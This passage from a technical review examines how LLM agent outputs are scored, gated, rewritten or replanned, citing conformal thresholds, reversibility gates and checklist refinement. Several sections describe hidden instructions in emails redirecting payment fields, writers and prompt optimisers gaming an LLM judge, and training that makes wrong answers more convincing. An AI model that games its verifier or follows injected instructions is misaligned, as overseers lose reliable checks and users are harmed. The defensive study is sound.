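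Liu and colleagues give a good reason to expect poor transfer. Their confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens the model produces, rescaled so that −3 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. A score of 0.93 therefore means a typical probability of about 81% per token, not a 93% chance that the action is right. When an agent clicks on a screen, most of its output is predictable formatting, and the coordinates that decide whether the click lands are a small part of the average. The same score can therefore correspond to different error rates in a chat and in a click.

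The paper proposes a threshold that rises from 0.80 for easy actions to 0.92 for hard ones, but it doesn't test this end to end on screen tasks. It projects an accuracy of 42.1% for agents without notes, close to the large model's 43.6%. However, its stated formula for the projection gives about 34%, which would mean losing much more accuracy in exchange for the savings.

The exact value of a threshold sometimes matters less than its decimal places suggest. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that blocks an agent's tool calls if they would be hard to undo. People write down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed and assign a weight to each method. The gate looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the call, gives the sequence the score of its weakest step, and blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

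Among 979 plans that the gate approved, the score took only four values.

| Score | Plans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 372 | 38.0% |
| 0.990 | 291 | 29.7% |
| 0.855 | 211 | 21.6% |
| 0.810 | 105 | 10.7% |

Moving the threshold within the range 0.80 to 0.81, or between 0.86 and 0.99, doesn't change any decisions on these plans. But raising it from 0.81 to 0.82 would block 105 of them. Tuning such a threshold to two decimals means choosing which of the four groups to let through.

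The groups also differ between uses. In a separate run, Kang and colleagues recorded how often at least one candidate action met various thresholds. For airline bookings, at least one met 0.80 in 36.6% of cases and 0.85 in 17.6%. For retail orders, at least one met both thresholds in every case, but 0.90 in only 48.9%. They did not measure how well the agents performed at these other thresholds. Their tests also leave it unclear whether the graded score helps at all. With one small model on the airline tasks, the full gate raised the average task reward by 0.080, while a version that blocked nearly every call that changes data raised it by 0.087.

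### Guarantees from a labelled sample

A calibration curve is an estimate, and the threshold it suggests may be too lenient by chance. Conformal risk control adds a safety margin that shrinks as the labelled sample grows. In the version that Kotte tests, it works as follows:

1. Choose a target error rate, such as 10%, and a tolerated chance of missing it, δ (delta), such as one in ten.
2. Collect a sample of outputs and record each one's score and loss. The loss is 0 for a correct output, 1 for a wrong one, and something in between if the output is partly right.
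3. Start with a high threshold that at least 20 outputs reach. Take the average loss of the n outputs at or above it and add the margin √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).
4. If the sum is no higher than the target, lower the threshold a little and repeat step 3. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a δ chance of selecting a threshold at which released outputs miss the target in the long run. This holds whatever the model or the quality of the score, since a bad score only makes the procedure withhold more outputs. But the labelled outputs and the future ones must be independent draws from the same source.

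The guarantee limits the average error rate across all released outputs, which is a weaker condition than the cost-derived limit on each output. In the worked example, an output should be released unchanged only if its chance of error is at most 2%. A group of released outputs can average a 2% error rate even if those just above the threshold are wrong far more often. The method also applies only to the upper threshold. Whether to rewrite or replan a withheld output still depends on costs.

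The margin in step 3 is wide for strict targets. With δ at one in ten, certifying an error rate of 2% would take about 3,750 outputs above the threshold, with no errors among them. Kotte compares this margin with one that accounts for the observed variation in losses, which would need about 350 outputs. A third method uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each output that losses will stay below the target. The threshold passes once the gambler's stake has grown tenfold.

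Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The simple margin certified a threshold for 51 combinations, the variance-based margin for 72 and the betting method for 80. In the main run, every certified threshold met its target on fresh test data. Over five repetitions with different random splits, each method missed once, in 261, 361 and 409 certifications respectively. The certificates are therefore reliable, but even the betting method could certify a threshold for only about a ninth of the combinations.

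Arithmetic explains most of the failures. Let μ (mu) be the error rate when the system releases everything, and a the target. If the system releases a share p of its outputs, at most ap of all outputs can be released errors. The withheld share is 1 − p, so it can contain at most 1 − p errors, which would mean that every withheld output is wrong. Hence μ is at most ap + (1 − p), and the system must withhold at least

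(μ − a) / (1 − a)

of its outputs. In the invented table from the first section, 30 of 100 outputs were wrong. To get the error rate down to 10%, even a perfect verifier would have to withhold 23 of them. The verifier in the table withheld 38 at a threshold of 0.80, and the extra 15 are the price of its mistakes.

For Kotte's hardest questions, where 80% of answers were wrong, a 10% error target requires withholding at least 78% of answers. A better model can lower that minimum, but a different score or more calibration data cannot. For extracting names from news text, the minimum falls from 36% with a 3-billion-parameter model to 16% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Relaxing the target also helps. At a 40% target, 28% of the name-extraction settings could get a certificate, though few users would accept reports that are 40% wrong.

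A better ranking of outputs brings the share withheld closer to the minimum. The best general score in these tests measured how well the model's answers agreed when it was asked the same thing several times. Combining several scores improved the ranking slightly, but a single score had already produced every certificate that the combination did.

The guarantee no longer holds when the data change. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one set of data and applied them to another in 16 runs, and 14 missed the target. A method that adjusts the threshold after every output also missed the target in 14 runs, at all seven speeds of adjustment. This was a severe test, because all of the new data sets had error rates of 40% or more against a target of 10%, and most of the misses follow from the minimum above. The adjusting method did much better on milder changes, cutting misses from 15 of 25 settings to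 1 when the data drifted in their original order.

A monitor that released outputs only while it could certify the error rate had no misses in the same 16 runs. On easier data, it released between 65% and 97% of outputs. But it requires feedback on whether each output was right, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that a method with feedback only on released outputs can't guarantee the target under arbitrary change unless it releases nothing. This limit applies to an outage team that finds out about errors only when an engineer acts on a report.

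A retry loop creates a change of this kind by itself. A rewritten report has been altered to fix problems the judge flagged, so it comes from a different distribution than a first draft. A threshold certified on first drafts therefore carries no guarantee for rewrites. The labelled sample should contain reports as the system would release them.

### Separate limits within one tool call

An average over a whole output can hide an error in the part that matters most. In a payment call, for example, text from an email may reasonably influence the message sent with the payment, but hidden instructions in the email should never change the account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to such calls with a separate threshold for each type of field, such as targets (recipients and accounts), passwords and other credentials, commands,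 or ordinary content.

Their score measures how much a field resembles untrusted text, minus how much it resembles the user's own request. A low score is good here, and the system allows a field if its score is at or below the threshold. For each type, the method picks the highest threshold at which

(violations allowed in the sample + 1) / (number of fields in the sample + 1)

stays within the error budget. A violation is a field that untrusted text changed against the user's wishes. With 400 target fields and a budget of 1%, for example, the threshold may let through at most three violations. This keeps the expected violation rate within the budget, provided that calibration and future fields are interchangeable.

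The left side is at least 1 / (n + 1) even with no violations in the sample, so rare fields cannot meet strict budgets. Samples of 145 to 531 target fields per model were enough for a 1% budget. Credentials appeared at most 22 times in any sample, so the lowest budget that could be certified for them, averaged over samples, ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled guarantee does not cover credentials alone, because all the violations the budget allows could be in credentials.

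A single budget for all fields has the same weakness on a larger scale. Targets made up about 12% of the fields, so a 1% limit on the overall average still permits violations in about 8% of targets. In a test with GPT-4o, violations got through in 10.5% of target fields under an overall budget of 10%, and in none under separate thresholds.

This protection prevented a lot of useful work. The table gives averages over six models, calculated from recorded runs, so the agents could not respond to a blocked call.

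| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if flagged calls are dropped | Tasks completed if flagged fields are restored | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One fixed threshold per field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal threshold for each type | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Restoring a field means replacing its value with a trusted one. Preventing the last two percentage points of successful attacks justifies the extra interventions only if the loss from a successful attack is large enough, so the decision again depends on the table of losses.

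Setting a separate threshold for each type of field did more for robustness than the conformal method. Rahman and colleagues tested the frozen thresholds under eight new conditions with different attacks or models. The conformal thresholds stayed within a 2% budget in all eight, but so did ordinary fixed thresholds set for each field type. After recalibration on the new data, the conformal version kept to the budget in 97.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 89.4%. When attackers no longer used text that appeared word for word in the field, the score became nearly useless. The recalibrated thresholds still held violations to 0.04%, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields.

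GSAR's score averages over claims in the same way. A system that runs repairs automatically could set a separate threshold for the claim that names the cause and apply the overall score to the rest of the report. Choosing that threshold would require a labelled sample of such claims, and each report has only one or two.

### Thresholds that depend on the next action

The same outage report may go to an engineer who will check it or to a program that restarts servers. It is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but an error would do more harm if the report goes to the program. In the worked example, making an error ten times as harmful lowered the limit for accepting from 0.02 to 0.002. Wang and colleagues develop this point for agents that rely on stored information. In their example, a delivery address that an agent saved sixty days ago may be good enough for sending routine documents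 but still worth confirming before the agent ships something valuable.

They prove that, with the chance of error held fixed, the best choice can shift as the cost of an error rises, from acting without checking, to checking, to declining without checking. Suppose, for example, that the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check is right 90% of the time and costs 1, and declining to ship costs 10.

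- If an error costs 15, a check is worthless. Even after a bad result, the address has a 50% chance of being right, so shipping has an expected cost of 7.5, which is still less than declining.
- If an error costs 100, shipping unchecked and declining both cost 10 on average. Checking first costs 3.8, including the price of the check.
- If an error costs 1,000, a good result still leaves a 1.2% chance of error and an expected cost of about 12. The agent should decline whatever the check shows, so it has no reason to pay for one.

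With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when the loss from an error is between about 31 and 720. A perfect check removes the upper limit, as long as the loss from running it is small enough.

Wang and colleagues turned the principle into a gate called AMV-Guard, which sits between an agent's plan and any action that changes something. The gate lists the facts that the action depends on and estimates how likely each is to be wrong. It then compares the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from deciding after each available check, including the resources the check uses. If any check lowers the expected loss, the gate runs the one that lowers it most, updates its estimates and recalculates. Otherwise, it lets the action proceed or declines it. If a check shows that a required fact is false, the agent has to propose a new action.

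Looking only one check ahead can make the gate stop checking too early, because two checks may be decisive together even if neither is useful alone. The gate therefore evaluates pairs when no single check is worth running. In one configuration, this step raised the share of safe actions let through from 17% to 100%, and the average cost of checking from 0.059 to 1.213.

In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with 640 test cases run three times, the gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that did not adapt its choice of checks to earlier results. Neither version let through a harmful action that the gate could judge. Running every check let harmful actions through in 23.67% of cases, because the checks could be wrong and that policy did not weigh their reliability. The gate was more cautious, and an approved action took place in 44.17% of cases, compared with 62.67% when the agent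 ran every check. Counting mistakes in the agent's plan, which the gate does not examine, 7.03% of all runs still ended in harm.

A separate test varied only how serious an error would be. The gate ran checks in none of the low-severity cases, 15.8% of the medium-severity cases and 62.8% of the high-severity cases. It let through no harmful actions in the high-severity cases, while a version that ignored severity let them through in 64.2% of those cases.

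The results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment, where Wang and colleagues used a simplified gate with a single check per action. The gate cost 21.3% less than the non-adaptive version, but it still approved harmful actions in 7.89% of cases. Agents completed 28.0% of their tasks with the gate, 30.5% with the non-adaptive version and 35.5% with no gate.

When the environment does not reveal the loss an error would cause, designers must estimate it. Wang and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate shifts the threshold between acting and declining without anyone noticing. A fixed threshold of 0.80 has the same weakness, though less visibly, because it implies a ratio of losses even if no one has worked it out.

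## Regenerating from the evidence already in hand

In GSAR, the model that rewrites a report receives the old draft, a one-sentence explanation from the judge, and the claims sorted into their four classes.

Kamelhar's pseudocode passes on only the draft and the explanation, and a one-sentence explanation can hardly cover every fault in a long report. The paper does not specify whether the writer also sees the raw tool output. In the outage report, the writer would need the log entry to replace "brief" with the actual duration. Without it, the writer can only delete or hedge the claim.

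Rewriting can fix a text that claims more than its evidence supports. The writer can change "caused" to "happened at the same time as", remove a guess, or correct a statement that a log contradicts. But rewriting cannot supply missing evidence. If nobody looked at the background jobs, the writer can only tell the engineer that the cause is still unknown.

The score does not separate these two situations, because it measures how much of a report lacks support, not why. The outage report scores in the middle band even though its most important gap, the cause, requires new evidence. A report with excellent evidence but several overstated sentences can fall below 0.65 and trigger an unnecessary replan. The judge's list of gaps in the evidence would be a more direct guide to the right response.

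### Completeness against support

Kamelhar describes regeneration inconsistently. In the definition, the writer changes the text "while preserving the claim set", but in the worked example, the right rewrite of the outage report "drops or softens" the two faulty claims.

If the claims and evidence stay the same, the score can change only if the judge labels a claim differently on the second reading. That change can be legitimate, because the judge extracts claims from the finished text and clearer wording may help it find support it missed before. But the label may also change by chance, or because the new wording sounds more careful. If the writer drops claims instead, the score rises because the report contains less.

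The table shows what GSAR's default weights do with three possible rewrites of the outage report, assuming the labels in the middle column.

| Rewrite | New labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the runaway job and the "brief" overload | none | 1.00 |
| Give the logged duration, and state that nobody examined the background jobs | tool match; grounded absence of evidence | 1.00 |
| Call the runaway job "one possibility" and leave "brief" as it is | complementary | 0.92 |

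The first two rewrites get the same score, although the second is much more useful to an engineer. The third only changes the text to present a guess as an alternative, and it passes comfortably with a false claim still in it.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested research agents that revise their reports in response to feedback, and found that the reports covered less after revision than before. The study measures how much of the feedback an agent incorporates separately from how much existing content it breaks, which a single quality score would combine.

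A threshold policy could similarly use two simple measures: the share of the draft's supported claims that survive the rewrite, and the share of a fixed list of questions that the report still answers correctly, such as what failed, when it started, how long it lasted and why. Deleting the two faulty claims from the outage report keeps every supported claim, so the first measure would be 100%. The second would be lower, because the report would no longer mention the duration or the cause. The policy should count an explicit "not known" separately from an omission, because the engineer can use it to decide where to look next.

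### When a rewrite is worth trying first

The argument for a middle band is mostly about cost. Let c be the cost of a rewrite, R the cost of a replan, and p the chance that a rewritten report passes. Replanning immediately costs R. Rewriting first costs c + (1 − p)R on average, because a failed rewrite still leads to a replan. Rewriting first is therefore cheaper when

p > c / R

If a replan costs 10 to 100 times as much as a rewrite, as Kamelhar estimates, trying a rewrite first breaks even when it succeeds 1% to 10% of the time. Both actions also need a new verdict from the judge. If the verdict costs as much as the rewrite, the break-even rate rises, but only to between 2% and 18%.

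The weakness of this argument is that it treats every pass as a success. Let q be the share of rewrites that pass although they are still wrong, let E be the cost of releasing one, and let p count only the rewrites that pass and are right. If R includes the cost of any errors that replanning leaves, the condition becomes

p > c / R + q(E / R − 1)

Suppose a rewrite costs 1, a replan 20 and a released error 100. The rewrite's break-even success rate is 5% if the second check stops every wrong report, but 25% if one rewrite in twenty is wrong and still passes. The quality of the second check can therefore matter more than the cost of the rewrite.

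Kamelhar tested the middle band by removing it. On the 200 overstated summaries, this added 52 to 84 replans, depending on the judge. The increase was smallest with GPT-5.4 and largest with Opus. A larger run gave similar proportions.

| Judge | Extra replans per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 283 |
| Claude Sonnet | 369 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 455 |

These numbers only count the summaries that scored in the middle band, though Kamelhar presents them as compute saved. The two policies treat all other summaries identically, so the result could not have come out differently. The test pipeline simulated both regeneration and replanning, and the paper gives no scores for repaired summaries, so the success rate p, on which the saving depends, is unknown. If a replan uses as much compute as 20 rewrites, the 84 rewrites with Opus as judge would save the equivalent of 756 rewrites at a 50%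 success rate. At 5% they would save nothing, and below that they would increase the total compute used.

The size of the band also depends on how the summaries were written. When Kamelhar did not ask the writer to overstate anything, the summaries' average scores were between 0.96 and 0.99 under all four judges, and removing the band made almost no difference. A deployment whose writer rarely overstates would have little use for the band, while one with a careless writer might do better with new instructions for the first draft.

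A loop of judging and rewriting can also be slow. *DTScribe* (2026) describes a system that uses local language models to extract descriptions of digital twins, which are software replicas of physical systems. Adding a judge loop increased processing time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds and raised average accuracy by around 2%. The paper recommends leaving the loop out where speed matters.

### Rewriting against a checklist

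The most detailed evidence on whether rewriting works comes from programs, which are easier to grade than reports. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write a short program to call several tools and may run it only once. The agents must make all corrections before any tool runs, so the setting resembles regeneration.

Their method works as follows:

1. A model reads the task and the tools' documentation and writes a checklist for that task. The items cover which tools to call, how to call them, where each value must come from and what form the result should take.
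2. A verifier marks each item of the draft program as pass or fail, suggests fixes, and gives a score from 1 to 10.
3. The writer revises the program using these marks, and the verifier scores it again against the same checklist.
4. The loop stops at a score of 10, after two rounds without improvement, or after five rounds. The system then runs the version with the highest score.

In one task, the agent had to decode a message by converting it from hexadecimal and then undoing a letter shift. The first draft did these steps in the wrong order, so it would have run without an error but printed nonsense. The verifier gave it 3 out of 10 and identified the wrong order as the fault. The second draft scored 10 and produced the right answer.

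LeVine and colleagues compared several methods on M3ToolEval, a test in which most tasks require multiple connected tool calls. The table gives averages over seven models.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 62% |
| Rewriting after free-form self-criticism (Self-Refine) | 64% |
| Best of five attempts, selected with a checklist for the task | 69% |
| Rewriting after running the program (Self-Debug) | 74% |
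| Rewriting with a general checklist | 78% |
| Rewriting with a checklist for the task | 86% |

Free-form criticism did worse than a single attempt for five of the seven models, but a list of specific faults helped every model. Self-Debug, which runs the program, helped less than the checklist because it retries only after an error message, and most of the faulty programs didn't produce one. This suggests that GSAR should give the writer the full list of sorted claims, and that a single sentence of explanation would leave out much of what the judge found.

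Nearly all the improvement came from the first revision, which raised the success rate by an average of 17 percentage points across four OpenAI models. Success rates then leveled off, which LeVine and colleagues acknowledge could mean either that the first revision had fixed what was fixable or that the models had run out of useful changes. On arithmetic-heavy tasks, one model's results got worse after the second round. One revision with specific feedback also achieved more than generating four more attempts and picking the best of the five.

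This kind of rewriting takes more computation than Kamelhar's "one additional LLM call". With GPT-4.1, the full method used 27,877 tokens per task, about 34 times as many as a single attempt, and took 30.0 seconds instead of 1.7. It still used about half as many tokens as choosing the best of five attempts with the same kind of checklist.

When Gemma-4-26B, a small open model, both wrote and verified programs, 87% of those that scored 10 were correct, as were 60% of those that scored 6, but none of those that scored 8. The misleading middling scores did no harm in RubricRefine, which revises everything below 10. A three-way policy such as GSAR would be much more exposed to such a verifier, because it uses middling scores to choose between a rewrite and a new investigation.

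Among programs to which Gemma's verifier gave the top score of 10, 87% of the revised programs were correct, compared with only 77% of the first attempts. Revision therefore does not have to make a passing score less trustworthy, at least when the feedback identifies real faults.

The method failed when the checklist was wrong. On API-Bank, where most tasks need a single call at a particular point in a conversation, rewriting fixed 2.0 to 2.2 wrong calls per trial of about 50 but broke 3.0 to 3.8 correct ones. The checklist often pointed to a call from another part of the conversation. In several cases, the agent had correctly cancelled a registration, but the verifier made it modify the registration instead.

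LeVine and colleagues also replaced the parameter names in the tools' documentation with false ones. GPT-4o then solved 60.0% of the M3ToolEval tasks in a single attempt and 42.1% with rewriting, because the verifier enforced the false names on correct programs. Shortened documentation lowered both results, but rewriting still did better than a single attempt. Rewriting could harm an outage report in the same way if a tool misdescribes its results, since each rewrite would bring the text closer to the misleading description.

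### Correction without outside evidence

A model with no feedback has to find its own mistakes. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer questions and then reconsider their answers without tools, hints or a second model. Pooled across the models, accuracy improved on every benchmark, but the averages hide very different effects on right and wrong answers.

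The paper gives the share of all questions on which an answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Dividing these shares by the number of answers that were wrong or right at the start gives the fix rate and the damage rate. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they are:

| Task | Correct before | Correct after | Fix rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas (SAT) | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% |
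| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

In the SAT problems, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check, so the model can tell which answers to keep. On the exam, it changed most of its few correct answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose because it had so many wrong answers to correct. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Even so, a higher average is not evidence that rewriting is safe for outputs that are already good.

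Stav and colleagues also had two models rate the subtasks of the reasoning benchmark by how easily an answer could be checked. The ratings correlated with the average gain at +0.65. In the word game Codenames, where clues are not simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. None of the tests covered summaries or other long texts, so the rates in the table do not carry over to outage reports. But a report is somewhat like the logic problems if its claims can be checked against a log that the writer can see.

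Outside feedback helps partly because it protects correct answers. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) compares ordinary self-correction with a version in which a correct answer always stays correct. The protected version exceeded the highest accuracy ordinary self-correction could reach. A real verifier offers only part of this protection because it sometimes rejects correct answers.

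Another safeguard is to keep the old version unless the new one is better. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) uses a judge to compare each revision with the previous one and stop when quality drops. With the judge, the fifth revision won 81% of comparisons with the second. Without it, the fifth won only 33%, so three more rounds of rewriting had made most answers worse. These figures measure preference, not correctness. GSAR makes no such comparison and overwrites the draft even if the rewrite scores lower.

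### Rewriting to please the judge

A writer that sees the judge's objections can learn to satisfy the judge without improving the text, which researchers call reward hacking. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 23 college application essays written by humans. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge for five rounds of editing. Human graders then scored the essays on the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions.

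With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the humans. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores rose towards the end, so the two did not move in opposite directions.

A second copy of GPT-3.5 that received one essay at a time, without the editing history, gave scores close to the human ones, so poor judgment by the model does not fully explain the gap between the editing judge and the humans. That gap was clear when author and judge received the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both received more. When they received different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. These results suggest that GSAR's arrangement is safer, because its judge receives the new text and the raw evidence but not the earlier drafts.

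Those models are long out of date, and later results on rewriting are less uniform. *Review Arcade* (2026) had models revise scientific papers over ten rounds of automated review. Scores rose for 36% of the papers, stayed the same for 42% and fell for 22%, so even ten rounds often failed to raise the score. The average increase was statistically significant, but it is unclear how much of it reflects better papers.

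The risk is greater when a system keeps what it has learned about the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that revised the instructions of an agent that looks for defects in code. The optimiser exploited the judge's preference for certain keywords by having the agent open every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision with which the agent identified defects stayed the same. As Wahi points out, a trick in shared instructions affects every later answer, rather than just the one being rewritten. An operator who tunes GSAR's rewriting instructions to maximise the pass rate would run this risk.

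Training a model on a judge's verdicts can have the same effect. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models using a judge's scores of their answers. The judge's score stayed near 0.9 over five rounds, while accuracy on new questions barely moved. The number of wrong answers hardly changed after the first round, but the wrong answers became more persuasive. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the original judge's false acceptance rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Rewarding matches with the known correct answer instead raised accuracy slightly and did not inflate the judge's scores. These results show how far a judge's false acceptance rate can shift when outputs adapt to the judge, but they don't estimate the effect of rewriting a report once or twice, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

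Kamelhar recommends using different models as writer and judge, for example Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, because a model that checks its own work has the same blind spots in both roles. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it, and there is little other evidence. LeVine and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 as writer with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as verifier and solved 86.1% of tasks, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 did both jobs. They ran only three trials of the mixed pair, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Pan and colleagues used the same model in both roles throughout. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, scores were also inflated when one model judged another, so using a different model as judge may not prevent the problem.

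A different judge may also simply be stricter, as the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus on the overstated summaries suggests. A fair test would compare pairs of models that release the same share of reports and count the errors in those reports.

A judge's skill at the particular task probably matters more than whether it comes from another company. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested a judge that first writes its own answer and then compares the candidate with it. On a task the judge could not solve, this made the results worse in both runs, and in one of them the system's final accuracy matched that of the judge's own answer. The study also found that a judge's competence depends on the task as well as model size. An outage team could measure its judge's competence by having engineers grade a sample of first drafts and rewrites without seeing the judge's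 scores. If the judge's scores rise from draft to rewrite but the engineers' grades do not, the writer is adapting to what the judge rewards.

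## Replanning and gathering new evidence

A rewritten report can state that nobody examined the background jobs, but filling that gap requires new evidence. In GSAR, replanning starts from the judge's list of gaps in the evidence. For the outage report, the only gap listed might be the lack of data on which jobs were running at 14:02. The coordinator would add a query for the job history to the plan and run the computing specialist again. The other specialists need not run again unless the new finding affects their work. The coordinator then merges the old and new summaries into a second report. The judge has to score the whole report because new evidence can change the label of any claim, including claims that the earlier evidence supported.

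### When new evidence is needed

Missing evidence is the clearest reason to replan. When a log contradicts the report, as with the "brief" overload, rewriting the report is enough. If two logs disagree about when the overload ended, rewriting can't resolve the conflict, so the agent has to find a third source or work out which log is wrong. GSAR's "contradicted" label fits both cases, so the agent can't choose the right response from the label alone.

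A judge may also abstain, giving no verdict. If it abstains because there is too little evidence, the agent should gather more. If the request timed out or the reply was garbled, the report may be fine, and the system should call the judge again. A system that treats every missing verdict as a failed report would start a new investigation whenever the judge's server goes down.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, built a web-search agent that chooses its next step from the type of failure and the remaining budget, without a numerical score. When the agent proposes an answer, a verifier marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. The agent then does one of the following:

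- finish, if the answer satisfies every condition;
- continue along the same line, if several conditions remain unverifiable but the line looks promising and enough tool calls are left;
- change course, if the evidence contradicts a condition or the remaining calls are too few to pursue the current line.

Before the agent continues or changes course, the verifier summarises the findings and the reasons for failure so that the agent does not repeat the same searches.

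With up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, a new agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 24.6% of the questions in BrowseComp, a difficult web-research test. A standard agent with the same limits answered 12.6%. The standard agent averaged only about 14 searches and one or two page visits, so part of the improvement may come from searching more. However, on a subset of 200 questions, the new agent also beat a majority vote over repeated standard runs that used a similar number of tool calls.

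A version that stopped at the first answer to pass verification scored 18.7%, and without the verifier it scored 15.4%. Removing the verifier took away all three choices at once, so this comparison does not show how much replanning contributes. Continuing to search after an answer had passed added 5.9 points, more than the 3.3 points the verifier added, which suggests that the verifier accepted many wrong answers.

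Extra tool calls don't guarantee extra evidence. Raising the standard agent's limit from 10 calls per tool to 100 increased its accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%. With a limit of 10, the agent reached 12.8% when Liu and colleagues showed it a running count of its remaining calls. A replan should therefore specify what to look for, as GSAR's list of gaps does, and how many tool calls the agents can use to find it.

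### Costs and actions that cannot be repeated

Kamelhar estimates that a replan costs ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite in model calls and tool runs. Replanning during an outage investigation also takes time, and evidence can disappear in the meantime. A machine that was failing may look healthy when queried twenty minutes later. The system should keep the earlier readings with their times and add new ones to them.

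Replanning is riskier when the agents' tools change things. Reading a log twice does no harm, but restarting a database, sending a payment or emailing customers a second time may do damage. The danger is greatest when a new plan starts from the beginning, as it does in VeriMAP, a system. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how its planner divides a task into steps and writes checks for each one. If a step fails its checks three times, the planner receives the failed plan and a record of what went wrong, then writes a new plan, which the system runs from the start. Restarting is harmless for the mathematics, programming and document questions in the paper's tests, but in a live system it would repeat the effects of any earlier step that the new plan keeps.

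Several precautions reduce this risk. The planner can receive a list of completed actions and plan from the current state. Each action can carry a unique identifier so that the receiving service can detect and ignore repeats. Tool calls that are hard to undo can go through a gate like the one Kang and colleagues built, or wait for a person's approval. For outage reports, the simplest arrangement is to give the investigating agents read-only tools and leave repairs to a separate program that acts only on accepted reports.

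### Repairing a plan or starting again

Replanning can mean changing the part of a plan that failed or writing a new plan altogether. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, treats these as separate choices and adds the option of giving up. In this theory, "replan" means only a completely new plan. The payoffs are:

repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·n·δ_R(d)

replan: V − c_P − σ·n·δ_P

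abandon: W

Here d is the share of the plan's n actions that the failure affects, and V is the value of completing the best plan still available. Δ(d) is the value lost if a repaired plan is worse than a fresh one. Repairing and replanning have costs c_R(d) and c_P, while δ_R(d) and δ_P measure how much each changes the plan, relative to its size. σ (sigma) is the cost that each change imposes on people or other agents who rely on the old plan. W is the value of the best alternative, such as handing the task to a person.

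Tewari assumes that as damage grows, repair takes more resources and gives less satisfactory results, while the value of a new plan stays the same. Repair can therefore go from better to worse than replanning at most once. The best policy is to repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage, unless a new plan is worth less than abandoning the goal. In that case, the agent should repair if that is worth more than abandoning the goal, and abandon it otherwise.

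In the paper's baseline example, a plan has 30 actions and V is 40. A new plan costs 3 and changes 80% of the actions. Repair costs 6d^1.2, loses 8d^1.5 in value and changes a share 0.25d of the actions, where d is the damaged share of the plan. If half the plan is damaged and changing actions has no cost, repair is worth 34.6 and a new plan 37, so the agent should replan. If each changed action costs 0.25, the new plan's 24 changes reduce its worth to 31. Repair changes fewer than four actions and is still worth 33.6, so the agent should repair the plan instead.

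The table gives the switch points for three prices when the alternative is worth 30.

| Price per changed action | Payoff of a new plan | Repair up to | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 32% of the plan damaged | replan |
| 0.25 | 31.0 | 65% | replan |
| 0.30 | 29.8 | 69% | abandon |

Once the price exceeds about 0.29, a new plan is worth less than the alternative, so it is never the best choice.

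These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the same amount of damage can justify different responses. Changing an outage team's plan of queries inconveniences hardly anyone, but changing a travel itinerary may disrupt colleagues, hotels and meetings. Tewari concludes that as language models make planning almost effortless, the inconvenience to others becomes the only reason to keep a damaged plan. This is too strong for agents that gather evidence, because easier planning does not reduce the resources needed to run the queries in the plan.

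The basic model also assumes that a new plan always works, but an extension in the paper's appendix allows it to fail. If it fails one time in five and the agent then falls back on the alternative worth 30, the new plan's payoff drops from 37 to 35 when changes are free. The switch point rises from 32% to 47%, provided that repairs always succeed. An agent whose second investigations often find nothing should therefore be slower to discard its first plan.

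### How damage spreads

The share d includes the actions that depend on a broken one as well as the broken action itself. If any single action is equally likely to break, the average number to recheck is

1 + R / n

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through intermediate steps. A chain of ten steps has 45 such pairs, so one failure forces the agent to recheck 5.5 actions on average. Two separate chains of five have 20 pairs between them, and the average falls to 3.

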